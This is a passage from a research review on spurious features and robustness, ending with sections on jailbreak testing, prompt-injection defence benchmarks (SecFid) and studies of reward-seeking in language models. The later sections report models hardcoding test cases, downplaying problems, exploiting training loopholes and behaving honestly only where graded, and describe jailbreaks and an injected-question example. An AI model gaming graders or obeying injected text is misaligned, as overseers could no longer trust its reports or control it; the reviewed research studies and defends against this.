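In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared specialized domain generalization methods on a common test suite, DomainBed, and found that well-tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM) did about as well as any of them (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*).

Wang replies in the tutorial slides that many of these methods extend ERM, so they should do at least as well as ERM unless someone chooses unrealistic settings. For example, RSC, which Wang helped develop, hides the internal features that a prediction depends on most, so that the model has to learn others. If nothing is hidden, RSC is the same as ERM.

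In *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point to specific settings in DomainBed. The suite let RSC hide up to half of the features, and at that level RSC barely learned anything. Randomly switching off up to half the units in some layers made the problem worse. Some batches had only eight examples, so methods that select the hardest examples had few to choose from.

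These are fair complaints, but they may not explain the whole result. Wang's slides describe DomainBed as averaging over settings, whereas Huang and colleagues describe a protocol that tries 20 random settings and keeps the best. Under the second protocol, a few bad settings should not decide the comparison. And a method that includes ERM as a special case is guaranteed to match ERM only if the developer can tell which setting will work on unseen data.

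Huang and colleagues preferred a later benchmark, OoD-Bench, which separates two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, the style is new, such as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches. In correlation shift, a spurious feature changes its relation to the label. RSC had done best on diversity shift and a weighting method had done best on correlation shift, so the team combined the two approaches. Their method, W2D, picks the examples with the highest loss in each batch and hides their most predictive features. Near the end of training, it uses all the examples so that none is left out.

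| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | W2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| OfficeHome | Diversity | 63.3% | 63.5% |
| Terra Incognita | Diversity | 42.6% | 44.5% |
| Camelyon | Diversity | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | Correlation | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| NICO | Correlation | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| CelebA | Correlation | 87.2% | 87.7% |

In OoD-Bench, a method gains a point for each dataset on which it scores above ERM's error bar and loses one for each on which it scores below. W2D got three points for diversity shift and one for correlation shift, and no other method in the comparison had a positive total for both. But the correlation shift point came from Coloured MNIST, a dataset of artificially coloured digits, where W2D scored only 0.2 percentage points above the error bar and another method reached 60.2%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that W2D had no statistically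 significant advantage on NICO and CelebA, the more realistic datasets. For Coloured MNIST and CelebA, they also chose settings using examples from the test distribution, which a developer would not normally have.

W2D therefore offers modest gains when the style changes. For correlation shift, which is closest to the turtle problem, these results give little reason to prefer it to ERM.

### When remedies conflict

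In 2023 Liu and colleagues reported finding no efforts to build a model with all four properties at once. A year later, Schrouff and colleagues measured fairness and robustness in the same models, but did not test resistance to attacks or the quality of explanations. They studied data balancing, which selects or weights examples so that the label no longer depends on the unwanted feature. Data balancing is a case of the third master equation.

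Balancing improved both fairness and robustness in the simplest experiment. Networks were trained to tell small digits from large ones in pictures with red or blue noise added. The colour predicted the answer in the training data but not in the test data. Without balancing, a network scored 71.7% overall and 38.0% on the worst-off combination of digit and colour. Balancing raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%, and nearly eliminated the difference in error rates between the two colours.

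It failed on more complicated data. Accuracy on the worst-off group was 55.5% when the data had a second unwanted feature, a green cross, and zero when the colour of the noise depended on both the digit and the unwanted factor, so that the two were entangled.

Schrouff and colleagues also found that balancing can interfere with a penalty like the one in the first equation. They added an artificial marker to product reviews and trained a language model to predict whether readers found each review helpful. Suppose reviews with marker A are rated helpful more easily than those with marker B, although their content is no better. To balance the ratings, a developer gives more weight to A reviews rated unhelpful and B reviews rated helpful. The A reviews now have worse content on average, so the marker has become related to the content. A penalty that removes everything related to the marker then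 removes useful information too. On the original data, a strong enough penalty made accuracy stable across different associations between marker and rating, but on the balanced data a medium penalty made it less stable. Weighting fits into the other equations mathematically, as Liu and colleagues say, but combining it with the penalty can do worse than using the penalty alone.

A fairness measure can improve while a robustness measure gets worse. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, blond hair is much rarer among men than among women. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair and tested it on balanced data. Adding a penalty cut the difference in error rates between men and women from 0.243 to 0.001, but average accuracy on the worst-off group fell from 31.4% to 14.6%, with large variation between runs. Balancing the training data raised that accuracy to 67.4%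 but only halved the difference in error rates.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features fully determine the answer. Take a target *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and a single training example with *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0. The simplest model that fits the example predicts 2*z*₁, because the example gives no information about the effect of *z*₂. If we add a spurious feature *s* = *z*₁ + *αz*₂, where *α* is a fixed number, the simplest model becomes *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + *αz*₂. If *α* is close to 2, the spurious feature supplies the missing information, and removing it makes the predictions worse. If *α* is −2, removing it helps.

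They found a similar pattern in CelebA with a small network that predicts whether a person is wearing lipstick. Earrings were the spurious feature. Removing them from the model's input lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but the effect varied widely between groups:

| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
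| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The smallest group gained the most, while people who fit the usual pattern did worse. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a value judgement that cannot be derived from the equations. Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that used both hair colour and earrings, its accuracy under the worst choice of earrings fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

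Part of the loss came from having only 1,000 labelled photographs. Khani and Liang used the original model to label 50,000 more and trained a new model on them without the earrings feature. It reached 83.2% overall and kept most of the gain for people wearing only earrings, at 58.7%.

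## Large language models, security and AI safety

The survey's master equations assume that a developer trains the whole model. Few developers can train a large language model from scratch, so most adapt a pretrained one. Liu and colleagues argue that their remedies still apply, because the usual ways of adapting a model also minimize average error.

### Adapting a pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters, usually in small steps and for only a few passes through the new data, so that the model stays close to where it started. Parameter-efficient tuning freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Prompting also leaves the model frozen, but a small encoder *h* alters the input before the model receives it. If Θ now stands for the frozen parameters and θ for the trained ones, each method looks for the θ that minimizes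 the average of a loss:

| Method | Loss on each example |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | ℓ(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*) |
| Parameter-efficient tuning | ℓ(*f*(*x*; [Θ; θ]), *y*) |
| Prompting | ℓ(*f*(*h*(*x*; θ); Θ), *y*) |

Like standard training, each method can therefore teach the model a spurious feature. For the same reason, a developer can add a penalty, altered data or example weights to any of them. Liu and colleagues found that researchers were already doing this. Some had trained prompts so that a second model could not tell which domain a text came from. Others had swapped the gendered words in a sentence and trained the model to treat both versions alike. Still others had given more weight to the kinds of search query the model handled worst.

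The algebra is correct, but the argument covers only adaptation. By then the model has already learned from web-scale data that the developer did not choose, and all three methods limit how much adaptation can change it. This preserves useful knowledge, and presumably spurious features too. Liu and colleagues also count a handwritten prompt as a special case of the third loss, but writing a prompt by hand involves no training objective to which a penalty could be added.

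Testing is also harder, because a large model may have seen the supposedly new domain during pretraining. A good score is then only weak evidence of robustness. Liu and colleagues therefore look to specialized fields such as medicine, law and finance, where large models still did noticeably worse in 2023.

### Human feedback

Developers also adapt language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, the reward model *r* has the loss

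$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 1.31.

In 2023 Liu and colleagues expected that combining human feedback with their own methods would work best. They thought human feedback suited qualities that are hard to define mathematically, such as politeness and following instructions, but noted that its developers had not designed it for robustness to attacks or distribution shift. The evaluations they cite found that it made models somewhat more robust, though attacks still caused large drops in performance. It also improved models' tone towards all social groups without reducing the disparities between them.

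The two kinds partly overlap, because the reward model also learns by minimizing an average loss. If the answers annotators prefer are mostly the longer ones, the reward model can learn to score length, and the language model will then learn to write long answers. Liu and colleagues mention a similar problem, in which developers found that their language model had overfitted to a reward model that was not robust. The survey's remedies for spurious features should therefore help reward models too.

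Some later evidence suggests that training a model for human-centred qualities can also make it more robust. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated an OpenAI result by training an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness. The model improved in domains outside its training and better resisted prompts designed to give it a harmful persona. Two other models gained much less, perhaps because the synthetic training data were not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve. The evidence is also indirect, because the training used rewards for traits chosen in advance instead of annotators' rankings.

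### The lab's safety tests

Wang's own work on language models has mostly concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its safety training should make it refuse. In *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods*, an August 2025 article from the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, Wang said that much jailbreak research tests systems in ways that people won't try. The standard example is a request for bomb-making directions, which Wang does not think users make. Wang wants more attention to requests that ordinary users are likely to make, such as those about suicide or manipulating a romantic partner. According to Wang, researchers and companies neglect these because it is harder to get a model to respond to them. Wang's aim is "security evaluation and mitigation that will make differences to the real world".

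This seems a sensible priority for a chatbot with millions of users, though the article gives no figures on what users ask. The risk also depends on how much harm an answer could do, so a request from one user in ten million can still be worth testing if a helpful answer could lead to many deaths.

Wang and the doctoral student Haibo Jin have led several projects that test models' safeguards. JAMBench tests moderation guardrails, the filters around a model, in four areas: hate and fairness, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Wang and Jin say most earlier work checked only whether a model recognizes a harmful request, not whether the safeguards stop a harmful answer. They proposed two countermeasures that cut the success rate of their jailbreaks to zero. That result applies only to the attacks they tried, and an attacker who knew about the countermeasures might find others that work.

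Another project found that safeguards can fail when a harmful request is reworded. This fits the older part of Wang's agenda, because if a model refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another, its refusal depends on something people consider irrelevant, much as the turtle classifier depends on the water. But a successful jailbreak does not show which features the model used. The team also developed GuardVal, which keeps generating new test prompts and adapts them to the model, so the test stays current as defences improve.

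The lab has also built a test of whether models comply with government guidelines on AI security. These guidelines often set broad requirements that developers cannot easily check, such as that AI should not violate human rights. The method turns each requirement into specific questions, then uses jailbreak techniques to see whether a model still complies. The school's article reports no compliance rates. Any score will depend partly on how the guideline is turned into questions, so here too someone has to decide what the model should withstand.

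### Defending against hidden instructions

Jailbreaks usually come from the user, whereas in prompt injection somebody hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it instead of the user. Developers usually judge a defence by how rarely the model follows injected instructions. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which Wang co-wrote with a colleague at Illinois and three Amazon researchers, shows that this measure does not distinguish a model that treats the injected sentence as ordinary text from one that drops it. A translation program that drops the sentence has translated the text badly, even though the attack failed.

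Their benchmark, SecFid, distinguishes these outcomes. In one example, the model has to list every university mentioned in a document. The team has inserted a question into the document about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers the question responds "California", one that treats it as text adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The benchmark has 1,168 cases, divided fairly evenly between counting, extracting names, translating and editing. The team ran them on 48 configurations of models, reasoning settings and defences.

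Security here is the share of cases in which the model does not obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which it does not ignore it. No configuration did well on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to prefer the legitimate instruction, raised Llama's security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Larger models often gained on one measure and lost on the other. From Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, security rose from 69.3% to 85.2% while fidelity fell from 77.3% to 67.7%. High reasoning settings raised security by 12.6 points on average and left fidelity almost unchanged.

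The definition of fidelity makes the trade-off look worse than it is. A model that answers only "California" hasn't listed any universities, but it counts towards fidelity because it did not *ignore* the inserted question. The underlying rates give a clearer picture:

| Model and defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
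| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

The rows do not add up to 100%, because a model can both obey a sentence and process it, and some answers fit no category. SecAlign lowered the larger model's fidelity by 25.5 points, yet the model processed the text properly more often than before. The comparison between the two defences on the smaller model is better evidence for the team's main point. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens are nearly equal in how often the model obeys, but DefensiveTokens made the model ignore more than half of the inserted text.

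The problem also appeared in 252 scenarios where an agent reads the output of a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never followed the inserted instructions, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%.

Hermon and colleagues then trained the smaller SecAlign model further on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer processing the text to ignoring it, and ignoring it to obeying it. On editing, which this training did not include, the share of text it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%. It still obeyed the text in fewer than 1% of cases, so the trade-off is not fixed.

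This result also qualifies the 2023 judgement of human feedback, because preference training can teach robustness if the preferences are about robustness. However, the preferences here came from the benchmark's labels rather than from annotators, and the inserted texts did not adapt to the defence as a determined attacker's would. The judgement is better supported for ordinary human feedback, since jailbreaks still worked in 2025.

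Better training cannot settle every case, because the right response depends on the task. If a product review tells the reader to disregard all other reviews, a translation should include that sentence, but a summary should not follow it. The right response also depends on what mistakes cost. Let α be the probability that a passage is an attack, *C*ₛ the cost of obeying an attack and *C*ₖ the cost of dropping harmless text. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α*C*ₛ, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)*C*ₖ. A system should therefore drop the passage when

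$$\alpha > \frac{C_k}{C_k + C_s}$$

Suppose that in translation, dropping harmless text is nine times as bad as obeying an attack. The translation system should then drop a passage only if the chance that it is an attack is above 90%. For an agent that makes payments, obeying an attack might be 99 times as bad as dropping harmless text, which lowers the threshold to 1%. If a passage has a 20% chance of being an attack, the translation system should keep it and the payment agent should drop it.

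This resembles the survey's rule that a study of robustness must specify what the model should be robust against. In both cases, someone must supply information that is not in the input. But the rule mostly concerns changes that should leave the answer the same, such as a new background behind a turtle, whereas a translation should change when someone inserts a sentence. So one has to specify the attack, what the model should do with the inserted text, and how bad each mistake would be. Hermon and colleagues derive this from decision theory rather than from the survey's rule, and they acknowledge that their formula leaves out other options. A system that kept the text but never treated it as a command would not face the choice.

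### Two senses of "aligned"

In Wang's work, a model is aligned if it relies on the features its human users would rely on. AI safety researchers more often ask whether a system's goals match human intentions. For example, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. A commuter who wants to arrive on time might reward a self-driving car for taking the motorway. If the car treats the motorway as the goal, it will take it even when it is jammed. The car may perceive the traffic perfectly, using every feature a human driver would, and still pursue the wrong goal.

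In both problems, a system learns a stand-in for what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right, because the coin it was supposed to collect always lay there, with a pneumonia classifier that recognized the hospital instead of the disease. A language model can likewise learn to produce whatever is rewarded by the grader that scores its answers, instead of what its designers intended. They call this reward-seeking.

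*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a related problem, in which language models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things that current models do to score well, such as hardcoding test cases and downplaying problems. It also considers how the motive to score well might eventually lead to humans losing power, though it calls this analysis speculative.

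Wang does not appear to have publicly commented on catastrophic risk, loss of control or AI regulation. The lab's work on everyday harms and government guidelines does not imply a position on these topics.

The interpretability methods that the survey mostly covers would be of limited use against reward-seeking, because they identify the parts of an input that affected an answer. A model's beliefs about its grader may be in its parameters rather than in the prompt, and detecting them may require looking inside the network. The survey also mentions some methods that do this, such as matching sets of neurons to the variables of a causal model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

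### Reward-seeking and the limits of varied data

Wang does not appear to have applied the theory of spurious features to reward-seeking, but it could be extended to it. The rules "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" call for the same behavior whenever the grader works as intended. In those cases, training scores cannot show which rule a model has learned, just as the turtle photographs cannot show whether a model relies on feet or water.

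Højmark and colleagues tried to separate the two rules by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite style, while the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the 50-point gap would show that the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. This test loosely resembles the term *c* in the 2022 error bound, but the researchers changed a belief instead of a background.

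They ran the test on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the model's response to other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader rewarded than the early version's did. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate the finding in the open model Olmo 3, so reinforcement learning does not always have this result.

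*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes traits that spread during training even though the reward does not target them, which is a closer parallel to spurious features. If correct answers happen to open with a cheerful phrase more often than wrong ones do, training that makes correct answers more likely will also make the phrase more common. The paper tracks such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with success. Wang's account suggests remedying this by varying the data until the phrase no longer accompanies correct answers.

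Variety may help with some traits but not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the causes.

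An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to show how this could happen. In each training environment,

$$\text{expected reward} = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, *r* is its average reward when it does, and *l* is its average reward when it uses skills specific to that environment. Training raises *p* as long as *r* is greater than *l*. In a single environment, *l* may reach *r* while *p* is still tiny, and reward-seeking then remains rare. With a hundred environments, reward-seeking learned in one can carry over to the others, so training in all of them raises *p*, while each local skill improves only in its own environment. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to prevail over local skills.

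The toy model assumes that reward-seeking is an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as other skills, though its author warns against taking the details too seriously. Variety should also help anything else that transfers. A reader commented under *Physics of RL* that arithmetic probably generalizes well without being reward-seeking, and Samyani and Jozdien's results suggest that truthfulness can also carry over to new domains.

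Still, the hypothesis points to a possible limit of Wang's account. Varying the backgrounds helps the turtle classifier because water then stops predicting the label, but varying the environments may not discourage reward-seeking, because trying to get reward still predicts reward wherever the model is good at it. Stakeholders can correct a grader that rewards the wrong thing, but a reward-seeking model would follow the corrected grader and might behave differently where it expected no grading. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can look identical to an aligned one while it is being graded. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence other than better scores, such as how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.
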